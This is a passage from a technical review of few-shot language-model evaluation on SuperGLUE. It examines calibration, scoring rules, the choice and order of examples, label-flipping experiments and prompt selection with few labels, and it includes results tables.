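| CB, 8 | 43.9 ± 8.4 | 53.0 ± 7.7 | 59.6 ± 11.3 | 65.0 ± 7.9 |
| RTE, 0 | 44.8 | 49.5 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| RTE, 1 | 49.6 ± 2.9 | 50.4 ± 2.7 | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 62.8 ± 2.3 |
| RTE, 4 | 44.0 ± 1.4 | 54.5 ± 4.7 | 58.7 ± 11.9 | 60.4 ± 8.1 |
| RTE, 8 | 49.2 ± 1.9 | 54.8 ± 2.8 | 66.2 ± 5.8 | 65.5 ± 2.5 |

Calibration raised most of the mean scores, and scores often varied less with the choice of examples in the prompt. For the 175-billion-parameter model with four examples on CB, the standard deviation fell from 19.4 points to 6.7.

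For the smaller model, calibration mostly raised scores from below the majority baseline to roughly the baseline. Its best calibrated scores are 54.2 on CB and 54.8 on RTE, where the baselines are 50.0 and 52.7. These gains are little evidence that the plain rule had hidden an ability.

Holtzman and colleagues report that their neutral-prompt correction usually beats calibration, but they took the calibrated scores from Zhao and colleagues instead of running the method themselves. On CB, the 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 51.8 with the plain rule in Holtzman and colleagues' paper and 44.6 in Zhao and colleagues' paper, probably because the templates differed. Each correction then added three correct answers, raising the scores to 57.1 and 50.0. The gap between the final scores therefore reflects the starting points more than the corrections.

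### When the corrections fail

Both corrections assume that a model's bias on a prompt without an item is the same as its bias on real items, which may be false. The result can also depend on the wording of the empty input. With one solved example on SST-2, the film-review task, Zhao and colleagues got 66.5% accuracy without calibration, 69.1% when the empty input was "the" and 79.4% when it was "the man." Every empty input they tried improved accuracy, but the results varied by ten points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* describes a later method, Batch Calibration, that estimates the bias from a batch of real unlabelled items instead.

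Calibration also treats the labels as equally likely beforehand, which is wrong for BoolQ and CB. A model that guesses "yes" on 90% of BoolQ's test questions has an expected accuracy of 59.8%. If a correction splits its answers evenly, expected accuracy falls to 50%, although the model is less biased. This may partly explain why the neutral-prompt correction lowered the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy on BoolQ by five points.

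Later results confirm that calibration on an empty input helps on average but not on every dataset. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) tested this method on BLOOM, an open multilingual model. With eight examples in the prompt, calibration raised average accuracy over nine datasets from 75.8 to 78.4 but lowered accuracy on one of them from 78.6 to 75.8.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when surface form competition can change the model's choice. They add up the probabilities of the permitted answers and subtract the total from 1. At worst, all the remaining probability belongs to paraphrases of the second-best answer, so if it is smaller than the gap between the top two answers, competition cannot have changed the choice. In their example, the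 top two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, which leaves 0.10, less than the gap of 0.20. In the earlier WiC example, "yes" has 0.30 and "no" has 0.24, which leaves 0.46, far more than the gap of 0.06, so competition could have decided the item.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside SuperGLUE. Listing the answer options in the prompt and adding one or two solved examples moved most of the probability onto those options. For instruction-trained models given two examples, competition from other wordings of the answers could have affected at most 5% of predictions.

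Higher probability on the permitted answers did not always mean higher accuracy. Listing the options substantially lowered the accuracy of two models trained only to predict text, OPT-30B and a GPT-3 model of about 6.7 billion parameters. The neutral-prompt correction helped when the prompt did not list the options, but it generally lowered accuracy for models that benefited from seeing them. Most small models now in use have had instruction training, and many templates name the options ("True or False?"), so the COPA gains of 2021 are a poor guide to how the correction would affect these models.

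Label bias explains only part of the sensitivity to template wording, at least in zero-shot tests. Zhao and colleagues found that calibration reduced the variation across 15 SST-2 templates when the prompt contained solved examples. Holtzman and colleagues used the same templates without examples and found that the neutral-prompt correction raised mean accuracy but did not reduce the variation. For the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, the mean rose from 56.1 to 66.2 and the standard deviation from 9.0 to 15.7. Before the correction, many of the templates probably scored near 50, which kept the spread small. After the bias was removed, the templates still differed in how well the model performed with them.

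### The form of the task

A scoring rule needs a set of answers to compare, and the form of the task determines that set. WSC shows how much this can matter, because an experimenter can either ask the official yes-or-no question or ask for the noun itself. The score that a system can get without understanding the text is different in each form:

| Form of WSC | How the experimenter scores it | Score without understanding, development set |
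|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Compare "yes" with "no" | 36.5 to 63.5, depending on label bias |
| Choose between two nouns | Compare the probabilities of the nouns | about 50 |
| Write the noun | Count exact matches with the right noun | near 0 for irrelevant text, higher for a noun picked from the passage |
| Write the noun, then convert to yes or no | Count any noun except the marked one as "no" | 63.5 for irrelevant text |

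The last two rows differ because of the items labelled "false", for which SuperGLUE records only that the marked noun is wrong, not which noun is right. An experimenter who asks the model for the noun must find the right answers elsewhere, drop these items, or convert the model's text back into a yes or no. With conversion, a model that writes nonsense gets all 66 "false" items right. GPT-3's few-shot score of 75.0 corresponds to 78 of 104 items, so Brown and colleagues evidently kept the "false" items. Depending on how they scored those items, 75.0 is either 11 points above guessing or far more.

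COPA also has two common forms. Holtzman and colleagues gave the model "The bar closed because" and compared the probabilities of the two continuations. Other templates list both alternatives for the model to choose from. The continuation form is close to ordinary text prediction and should suit a model without instruction training. Results from Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the listed form could put such a model at a disadvantage. The form may therefore affect how a small model without instruction training compares with an instruction-trained one on COPA.

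Even templates for the same task often use different answer text. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, collected the templates written for T0 and found, for each task, the largest group that uses the same answer text for every item. This group contained all eight usable templates for COPA and nine of ten for RTE and WiC, but only seven of ten for WSC and eight of 15 for CB. Differences in accuracy across CB's templates can therefore come from both the question wording and the label words.

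### GPT-3's 0.0% on WiC

Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 0.0% on WiC, a result Schick and Schütze could not explain. Any explanation offered here is an inference, though arithmetic rules some out.

A model that guesses on WiC scores about 50%, whatever its label bias. To get all 638 items wrong while choosing between "yes" and "no", it would need to identify the right answer almost perfectly and then give the opposite one. GPT-3 could not identify the right answers that reliably, since it scored close to chance even with 32 examples. Swapped labels don't explain a score of zero either, because swapping them would leave a near-chance score close to 50%.

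The most likely explanation is that the scoring did not restrict GPT-3 to the two permitted answers. GPT-3 may have written free text that began with some other word, and a scoring program that looked for an exact "yes" or "no" would have marked every item wrong. Solved examples would fix this by showing GPT-3 the answer format, which fits the jump from 0.0 to about chance. A fault in the scoring program, such as comparing the output with the wrong strings, could also have produced the score of 0.0.

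Sadrieh and Štefánik observed a similar pattern in small models. They scored answers with Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the model's text shares with the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 11 datasets, five of them from SuperGLUE, Llama-3.2-1B without instruction training averaged 0.051. They attribute scores this low largely to the model not following the prompt's format. Four solved examples raised its average to 0.192 and Qwen3-0.6B's from 0.093 to 0.457. A score near zero under generation scoring therefore suggests that the model isn't producing answers in the expected form, and gives little information about whether it could tell right answers from wrong ones.

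### Does scoring create prompt sensitivity or hide it?

One group of researchers argues that rank classification exaggerates how much models depend on prompt wording, while another argues that it conceals this dependence.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that customary scoring methods exaggerate the effect of prompt wording. They tested seven instruction-trained models, four of them open models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 12 prompt templates on each of six benchmarks. They first scored the answers in the customary way, which for multiple-choice tasks meant comparing the probabilities of the options. Then they had the models write out their answers and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each one matched the correct answer.

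On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B scored between 25% and 90% under rank classification, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points under rank classification and 0.5 points with the judge. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent with the judge. The average rank correlation between two templates, which is 1 when they order the models identically, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

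Most ARC questions have four options, so guessing would give a score of 25%. A model that scores 90% with another template can clearly answer most of the questions, so in this case the scoring failed to count its correct answers. Hua and colleagues also found that a carefully designed strict rule can work well. On MATH, a set of competition problems, their program matched equivalent forms of the same expression and gave results about as stable as the judge's.

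None of the six benchmarks is part of SuperGLUE. Switching to the judge also changed how the models answered, since they wrote their answers instead of having their probabilities compared. The results show that this form of rank classification was unreliable for these models, but not whether the problem was comparing probabilities or the particular answer strings used. Rankings were still unstable on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where the rank correlation for the same four models was only 0.50 even with the judge.

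Sadrieh and Štefánik argue that rank classification can hide a model's sensitivity to prompt wording. It requires only that the right option be slightly more probable than the others, so a change of wording could alter what the model would write, including whether it answers in the right format, without changing which option ranks first. They instruction-tuned four small models and tested them on the 11 datasets with several templates for each. The table shows results for the models trained on a single template per dataset. It gives the scores for the worst and best templates on each dataset, averaged over the datasets.

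| Model | Rank classification, worst to best (%) | Gap | Rouge-L, worst to best (× 100) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 42.9–53.1 | 10.3 | 30.8–61.8 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.3–54.5 | 14.2 | 21.0–62.9 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8–65.1 | 19.4 | 51.9–73.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7–53.0 | 7.3 | 41.6–75.3 | 33.7 |

The gap is smaller under rank classification for all four models, but it doesn't disappear. Llama-3.2-1B still ranges from 40 to 54. Chance accounts for part of this variation, especially on small tasks such as CB.

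Sadrieh and Štefánik's explanation for the small gaps does not fit Qwen3-8B's scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh's thesis on the same four models, attributes the stability of these scores to a ceiling: a capable model gets the order right with any template. But Qwen3-8B's average accuracy is only about 50%, compared with about 42% for random choice on these 11 datasets, most of which have two or three options. Its scores are therefore more likely to be stable because they are low.

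The thesis also measures how much the score on a single item varies between templates, counting only items that the model gets right with at least one template. For Qwen3-0.6B, this variance was lower under rank classification (0.065) than under Rouge-L (0.133), as expected if ranking hides variation. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was much higher under rank classification (0.165) than under Rouge-L (0.036). The two measures are not strictly comparable, because rank classification scores each item 0 or 1 while Rouge-L gives partial credit. Still, these figures don't support a general rule that ranking hides variation.

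Hua and colleagues' criticism also applies to Rouge-L. Rouge-L compares strings of words, so a right answer in unexpected words gets a low score, and some of the large gaps in the table may come from that. Examples in the thesis show that this can't be the whole explanation, because the model's choice also changed with the wording. Sadrieh picked the six COPA items on which one trained version of Llama-3.2-1B varied most, and read its answers to seven templates. The model always wrote one of the two alternatives, so the matching couldn't have mis-scored its answers. It was right in 20 of the 42 cases, and individual templates got between two and five of the six items right. In one item, a couple got engaged, and the model answered that they planned a wedding with three templates and that they took some time apart with the other four. These are the six most extreme items, so they don't show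 how often this happens.

The two sides disagree less about individual items than about averages. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. Gemma-2-9B was right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions and 52% of the GPQA questions. So even where the average barely moved, changing the wording changed whether some answers were right. The thesis compares the gap between the best and worst template for a whole dataset with the average gap for a single item. The two gaps would be equal if one template were best for every item and another worst for every item. On average, the dataset gap was less than half the item gap, because different templates suited different items.

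WiC is an extreme case. For the three smaller or Llama models in the study, the gap for the whole dataset was only 7% to 22% of the average gap for a single item. This could mean that each template suits particular WiC items, but a model that can't do the task and guesses differently with each template would also produce this pattern. The WiC average can therefore stay steady across templates while individual answers change, which is visible only in the item-level results.

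## Experiments on the number, choice and order of examples

Adding solved examples to a prompt can affect a model's answers in three ways. The examples repeat the template with "yes" or "no" in the answer position, so the model moves probability from other words to those two. They can also shift the balance between the two words, since a prompt with 20 "yes" examples and 12 "no" examples tends to favour "yes". Finally, they pair items with correct labels, from which a model could in principle work out the task. The first effect alone can raise the score a lot under generation scoring, but it doesn't change the score under rank classification, where only the balance between the permitted answers counts.

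### From one example to 32

Brown and colleagues tested every size of GPT-3 with one example in the prompt and with 32. The table gives the change in development-set score, in points, from one example to 32. It leaves out WiC, where scores are close to chance in both cases, and MultiRC, whose published one-example scores repeat the zero-shot ones. The average in the last row includes both tasks.

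| Task | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | −9.5 | −1.1 | +1.6 | +0.4 | +1.9 | +1.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| CB (accuracy) | −12.5 | +5.3 | 0.0 | +21.4 | +10.8 | +26.8 | +10.7 | +17.8 |
| COPA | +5.0 | 0.0 | +6.0 | +3.0 | +7.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +5.0 |
| ReCoRD (accuracy) | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −1.2 |
| RTE | −0.8 | +1.1 | −2.6 | +1.4 | +1.4 | −5.4 | +4.3 | +2.5 |
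| WSC | 0.0 | +1.9 | −5.8 | −13.5 | −3.8 | +6.7 | +8.7 | +5.8 |
| SuperGLUE average | −4.2 | +1.1 | +0.1 | +2.2 | +3.1 | +3.9 | +2.6 | +4.3 |

For the six models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, going from one example to 32 lowered the score in 10 of 36 cases. It raised the score by three points or more in only nine, eight of them on CB or COPA. The two larger models scored lower with 32 examples in one of 12 cases. The largest gain, by the 6.7-billion-parameter model on CB, is partly due to a low starting score. With one example, the model got 19 of the 56 items right, nine fewer than the majority baseline.

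The first example raised the SuperGLUE average by 7 to 14 points at every model size, much more than the other 31 did. For the 125-million-parameter model, nearly all of that gain came from CB and WiC, where it had scored 0.0% without examples. Scores of zero suggest that the model answered in the wrong form, as with GPT-3's WiC result, and one example is enough to show the right form. Schick and Schütze therefore measured GPT-3's gains starting from one example instead of none, so that the gains would not include fixing a broken zero-shot test.

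Few-shot fine-tuning improved scores more with the same number of labels. Compared with using the templates without training, fine-tuning on 32 examples raised ALBERT's exact-match score on MultiRC from 3.9 to 38.9, its COPA score from 72.5 to 90.0 and its WSC score from 59.9 to 80.8. This comparison starts from no examples instead of one, which makes the gain from fine-tuning look somewhat larger, but Schick and Schütze found no task on which training made ALBERT worse.

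In-context testing, unlike fine-tuning, requires all the examples to fit into the model's input together. FewGLUE's 32 MultiRC examples, each with a whole passage, are about five times too long for GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens, and ALBERT's limit is only 512. Even 32 examples from CB, which has short texts, come to about 2,500 tokens before the template adds any words, according to the average lengths that Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) list in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*. Some of the prompts behind GPT-3's "32-example" scores may therefore have contained fewer than 32 examples. Current small models accept much longer inputs, so the limit now matters mainly for interpreting the older results.

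### Which examples are drawn

Schick and Schütze trained ALBERT on FewGLUE and on two other random draws of 32 examples. To isolate the effect of the labelled examples, they combined the fine-tuned copies' predictions directly, without the final classifier trained on unlabelled text.

| Training examples | CB (accuracy / macro-F1) | RTE | MultiRC (exact match / F1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
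| FewGLUE | 83.9 / 76.2 | 66.4 | 38.9 / 76.2 | 68.0 |
| Second draw | 82.1 / 57.4 | 61.4 | 39.2 / 77.9 | 63.2 |
| Third draw | 87.5 / 84.0 | 61.4 | 34.7 / 76.3 | 67.6 |
| GPT-3, in-context | 82.1 / 57.2 | 72.9 | 32.5 / 74.8 | 65.4 |

Between the best and worst draws, CB accuracy differs by only three items, but macro-F1 differs by 27 points because of the five neutral items. Training on FewGLUE gave 14 more correct answers on RTE than training on either of the other draws. The 4.8-point gap between the first two averages would move the eight-task average by 1.8 points, twice PET's lead over GPT-3. Three draws are too few to estimate the usual spread, and retraining on the same examples would probably produce some of this variation.

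Brown and colleagues, however, told Schick and Schütze in private correspondence that the exact choice of examples had little effect on GPT-3's performance. Schick and Schütze suspect that this is because in-context testing benefits less from examples.

A simpler explanation may be that Brown and colleagues drew new examples for each test item on every task except WSC and MultiRC. Suppose half of all possible draws give 80% accuracy and the other half give 60%. A test with one fixed draw would score 80% or 60%, but a test that redraws for every item would score about 70% each time. The published score is then stable even if accuracy varies a lot from one draw to another.

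The choice of a fixed draw affects GPT-3's accuracy, at least when the draw is small. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, its uncalibrated accuracy on CB varied more across draws of four or eight examples than ALBERT's did across its three draws. Nobody in these studies repeated the test with fixed draws of 32 examples, and accuracy might well vary less across those. The use of a single draw for WSC could also help explain why GPT-3's scores on that task rise and fall between model sizes, including the 13.5-point drop at 1.3 billion parameters.

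### The order of the examples

Lu and colleagues tested four fixed examples in all 24 orders, using GPT-2 models with 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion. On SST-2, the film-review task, some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Most of the bad orders made the model give nearly every review the same label. In a test with two examples, calibration raised the scores, but the scores still varied a lot with the order.

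They also tested RTE and CB, using five sets of four examples in 24 orders each. For the largest model, they used two sets and 12 orders to save money. The standard deviations below reflect differences between sets as well as order. The "best orders" columns average the four orders that did best on the test items, so choosing them required the test answers.

| Model | RTE, all orders | RTE, best orders | CB, all orders | CB, best orders |
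|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 49.7 ± 2.7 | 56.8 | 50.1 ± 1.0 | 52.1 |
| GPT-2 0.3B | 48.8 ± 2.6 | 53.9 | 50.2 ± 5.3 | 62.5 |
| GPT-2 0.8B | 53.2 ± 2.0 | 57.3 | 38.8 ± 8.5 | 53.2 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 55.0 ± 1.4 | 58.2 | 53.8 ± 4.7 | 63.9 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 48.6 ± 1.9 | 53.4 | 50.4 ± 0.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-3 175B | 70.8 ± 2.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 ± 5.1 | 83.0 |

The small models' accuracy varies much less across example orders on RTE than on SST-2, where the standard deviations were 8 to 13 points, but on RTE it stays near the majority baseline of 52.7. Their best orders beat their average by three to seven points, which isn't evidence that they can do the task. If a model guessed at random on the 256 RTE items in this test, the best four of 24 runs would beat its average by about 4.5 points. Lu and colleagues suggest that no good prompt may exist for models of this size on these tasks. Current small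 models can do RTE, so a bad order could lower their accuracy more than these results imply.

A good order for one model was often a bad one for another. With one order, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 88.7% on SST-2 and the 0.8-billion version scored 51.6%. The rank correlation of the 24 orders between the two GPT-3 models was only 0.05. Adding more examples did not reliably reduce the variation between orders. Giving two models the same examples in the same order makes the comparison repeatable, but it may still favour one of them by accident, so averaging over several orders is safer.

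*Order Matters* (2025) separately measures the effects of which examples are chosen and how they are ordered, by comparing standard deviations within groups of prompts. It likewise reports that orders that work well in every setting are hard to find.

### Do the labels have to be right?

If a model learns a task from its examples, wrong labels should lower its accuracy. To test this, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in the prompt with random ones. They used 16 examples, up to five random draws and 26 datasets, including RTE, CB and COPA. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and scored each in two ways. The direct method compares the probabilities of the labels given the item, as in ordinary rank classification. The channel method compares the probabilities of the item's text given each label.

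Giving the examples random labels lowered scores by zero to five points in nearly all cases. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks, and the prompts still scored higher than prompts without examples. Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences from news articles lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. With the direct method, replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points. Examples with only texts or only labels were about as useful as no examples, or worse.

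Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which labels exist and how the two are laid out. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this in small models. With the direct method, GPT-2 Large, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even when the examples had correct labels, so random labels couldn't make them much worse there.

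The other problem is that classification was scored by macro-F1. On RTE, a model that always answers "entailment" has a macro-F1 of 34.5, while one that guesses at random has about 50. Examples can therefore add about 15 points just by getting a model to use both labels, whether or not the examples are labeled correctly.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) is a direct reply. It uses accuracy and fits a straight line for each of 17 classification datasets:

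accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of example labels that are correct)

With the direct method, the average slope β₁ for GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX was about 0.31. On that estimate, making every label wrong lowers the score by about 31 points. On a two-label task, where random labels are right half the time, randomising them lowers it by about 15 points, three times the largest typical drop that Min and colleagues report. The slopes ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, so the average over datasets obscures large differences.

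A hate-speech dataset had the steepest slope, but part of that slope may have little to do with learning. When one label is much more common than the other, corrupting the labels also changes how often each appears in the prompt, which shifts the model's label bias. Balancing the labels in the prompt reduced the effect on such datasets, but the average slopes were still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J.

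The reply also finds that slopes below 0.1 occurred mostly on tasks where the model barely beat guessing. Insensitivity to labels is informative only if the model does the task well with correct labels, and the small models in the original experiment had the same problem. This makes the reply more convincing than the original experiment where they disagree.

### Flipped labels

Random labels contradict one another, so a model might ignore them. Flipping the labels creates a consistent rule, because every "entailment" example is labelled "not entailment" and vice versa. A model that learned this rule perfectly would get nearly every item wrong when scored against the normal answer key.

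Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped a growing share of the example labels on six two-label tasks, including RTE. They used 16 examples per label and 100 test items per task. With all labels flipped, the average accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large instruction-trained model from OpenAI, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The smaller models' scores stayed fairly flat and often did not drop below guessing. GPT-3 did not fall significantly below guessing at any size from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The accuracy of PaLM, Google's model family of 8 to 540 billion parameters, fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-trained versions did not fall below guessing. Instruction training apparently made the models rely more on the usual meaning of the label words.

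Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight tasks, using eight newer models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and up to eight examples. None of the tasks is in SuperGLUE, but two of them, MNLI and SNLI, are entailment tasks with the same three labels as CB. For these two, "flipped" means that each label is replaced with the next of the three. The table shows the accuracy of the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B.

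| Task | No examples | Eight, correct labels | Eight, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (entailment) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 60.2 | 74.8 | 53.9 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| Average of eight tasks | 69.5 | 79.3 | 52.8 |

On the entailment tasks, correct examples added 15 to 17 points, while examples with flipped labels added nothing. Both prompts had the same layout and list of labels, so the gain depended on the labels being right. On QQP, however, flipped examples raised accuracy by 31 points, perhaps because they corrected a strong label bias. Such a bias would explain why the zero-shot score was below 50 on a two-label task.

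Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot learn flipped labels, citing a "semantic override rate" of zero. That rate is zero by definition, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do. The accuracies support a weaker conclusion, since Llama followed the flipped examples about half the time on SST-2. Accuracy on the film-review tasks dropped by 5 to 10 points with one flipped example and by more than 40 with eight, so more examples might have pushed it well below 50%.

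Other results also suggest that small models use the labels to some extent. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tests the LLaMA and Falcon families with 100 random draws of examples. When correct labels led a model to do better than guessing, flipping them usually made it significantly worse. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models of 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters can learn flipped labels on tasks that depend on a given text. It counts the flipped answers as correct and measures the gain from adding examples. A model that can already do the ordinary task starts with a low score under this scoring, so a gain may only mean that it has moved from the usual answers towards guessing.

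### Two meanings of "learning"

Min and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a model can learn from a prompt. In the strict sense, it learns from the examples how inputs relate to labels. In the broader sense, it becomes more accurate by adapting to the format, the labels and the kind of text. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompt or recognises tasks seen in training.

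Ordinary SuperGLUE scores can't show whether a model learned the task from the examples or already knew how to do it, because label words such as "yes" and "true" suggest the right answers. Meaningless labels test this more cleanly. Wei and colleagues replaced the label words with "foo" and "bar", so that only the examples showed what each label meant. With eight examples per label on RTE, PaLM stayed around chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and did well only at 540 billion. On easier tasks such as SST-2, even small models did better than chance. Instruction training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy with these labels by 9.6 points, averaged over the tasks.

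Brown and colleagues' word puzzles also required skills the model was unlikely to have learned in training. In one, it had to remove punctuation and spaces inserted between a word's letters. The largest GPT-3 solved 8% of these puzzles without examples and 67% with 100 examples, while the 6.7-billion-parameter version solved only 11% with 100. Small models of that generation could evidently learn a little of a new skill from a prompt, but much less than the largest model.

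When in-context examples raise a small model's accuracy on SuperGLUE, the gain needs a control before it counts as evidence that the model learned the task. Running the same prompts with shuffled labels takes little compute. If the model beats chance with the correct labels, this comparison shows how much of the gain depends on them.

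## Experiments on choosing prompts and settings without extra labels

A "32-example" score can depend on far more than 32 labels. An experimenter who writes four templates for RTE, tries each one on the 277 development items and keeps the best has used 309 labelled items, 32 to train the model and 277 to choose the template. Using development scores to decide when to stop fine-tuning or which learning rate to use also relies on these extra labels. FewGLUE has 256 labelled examples across its eight tasks, while the development sets have more than 19,000 items.

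Choosing a template on the development set raises the reported score in two ways. It finds templates that really are better, and it favours templates that happened to do well on those particular items. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains the second effect, known as the winner's curse. Even if several prompts are equally good, their measured scores differ a little, and the highest is usually too high. If the errors of two templates overlap as much as those of two models usually do, the highest-scoring of four equally good templates will score about 2 points too high on RTE and 4 on CB.

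*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) compares the gain from choosing the best of 36 prompts with the gain expected from chance alone. Each prompt's score was its label-balanced accuracy on the group of items the model handled worst. On a dataset of online comments, the best prompt gained 0.019 over the starting prompt, less than the 0.027 expected from chance. On the entailment dataset MNLI, the best gain was 2.7 times the chance level, so chance alone does not explain it.

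### Three settings called "few-shot"

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, divide few-shot experiments into three settings according to the labelled data they use:

- In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the experimenter has a few examples of the target task and labelled data from many other tasks.
- In tuned few-shot learning, the model learns from a few examples, but the experimenter chooses the prompt or other settings on a large labelled development set.
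- In true few-shot learning, the few examples are all the labelled data there is, and every choice has to be made with them.

They place GPT-3's results in the tuned setting, because Brown and colleagues tried different phrasings and numbers of examples to improve development accuracy. They argue that a tuned method should compete with methods trained on all the labels it used, including those in the development set. An experimenter with 309 RTE labels could instead train on most of them.

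Perez and colleagues also suggest that templates look so valuable partly because researchers tune them on many labeled examples. Le Scao and Rush estimate that a template for RTE is worth 282 training examples, but that figure is for the best template, and finding it could take all 277 examples in RTE's development set.

### Choosing a template with five examples

Perez and colleagues tested two standard methods of choosing prompts and settings without extra labels. The first is cross-validation. With five labelled examples, the experimenter puts four into the prompt, records the probability the model gives to the correct label of the fifth, and repeats this until each example has been left out once. A template's loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, and the experimenter chooses the template with the lowest loss.

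The second method, minimum description length, tests each example using only the examples before it. The model predicts the first label with no examples, the second label with one, and so on. The name comes from data compression, because the summed loss measures how much information someone would need to transmit the labels if the receiver had the model's predictions. For N examples, the two losses are:

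cross-validation = −(1/N) Σ log P(yₖ | xₖ, all the other examples)

description length = −(1/N) Σ log P(yₖ | xₖ, examples 1 to k − 1)

Perez and colleagues averaged both over all 120 orders of the five examples. They scored templates by probabilities because accuracy on five examples can take only six values, so templates would often tie.

Five examples are so few that a single one can decide which template cross-validation picks. For example, on a two-label task, a hypothetical template A might give the correct label a probability of 0.6 on all five examples, for an average loss of 0.51. Template B might give it 0.95 on four examples and 0.45 on the fifth, for an average loss of 0.20. Cross-validation would then pick B, even though A gets one more example right. If B's probability on the fifth example were 0.02 instead, its average loss would be 0.82 and cross-validation would pick A.

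They tested GPT models of different sizes with three templates each for RTE and CB and four for WiC, taken from Brown and colleagues and from Schick and Schütze. They drew five training sets per task and measured accuracy on the full development set. The templates chosen with five examples usually scored several points below the best template and did not consistently beat the average one. On CB, cross-validation picked a better-than-average template between 1% and 83% of the time, depending on the model. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the template chosen by cross-validation had a 20% chance of scoring 15 points below average.

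On WiC, the corresponding range was 38% to 82%. This is weak evidence about cross-validation, because GPT-3 scores close to chance on WiC with every known template, so the templates differ very little in accuracy. The comparison with the best template is also slightly unfair on all three tasks, because Perez and colleagues chose that template using the same items they scored it on, so its score is partly luck.

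A larger experiment on factual questions, such as where Dante was born, gave similar results. It tested nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on 41 kinds of fact with about 12 templates for each. Choosing a template with five examples closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average template and the best. For models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, the chosen template beat the average about 56% of the time. Using more computation or more examples, up to 40, did not reliably improve the choice.

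In the same experiment, a smaller model with a template chosen using held-out labels often outscored a larger model with a template chosen using five examples. A small model can therefore seem to match a larger one because its prompt was chosen using more labels.

### ADAPET with and without the development set

Perez and colleagues then tested the choice of fine-tuning settings with ADAPET, a successor to PET that had the best published few-shot average on SuperGLUE at the time. ADAPET trains ALBERT to judge whether each label is correct for an item and to fill in hidden words of the item when given the label. Its developers had used the development set to choose when to stop training and what share of words to hide. Each setting had four options, giving 16 combinations.

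Perez and colleagues trained ADAPET on FewGLUE and on three other random sets of 32 examples. They used the first template for every task to avoid tuning the template.

| Choice of settings | SuperGLUE average | Standard deviation over training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 16 | 69.4 | 1.5 |
| Average of 16 | 73.9 | 1.2 |
| Chosen by description length | 73.4 | 2.8 |
| Chosen by cross-validation | 73.0 | 2.1 |
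| Best of 16 | 77.2 | 0.9 |

With the best settings, ADAPET reproduces its published average of 77.3, which had put it ahead of iPET (76.8), PET (74.1) and GPT-3 (73.2). With settings chosen by cross-validation, it falls below all three, though it trails PET and GPT-3 by too little to be meaningful given the variation between training sets. The experiment shows more clearly that cross-validation with 32 examples did no better than picking settings at random.

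Some of the 4.2-point drop from 77.2 to 73.0 reflects luck that had raised the best-of-16 score, so the model itself need not have become 4.2 points worse. The last column below estimates how far the best of 16 equally good settings would score above their average by chance, under the same assumption about overlapping errors as before.

| Task (accuracy) | Average setting | Chosen by cross-validation | Best setting | Best minus average | Gap expected from luck |
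|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 79.0 | 78.9 | 80.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| CB | 85.9 | 83.9 | 89.8 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| COPA | 81.1 | 80.5 | 84.8 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
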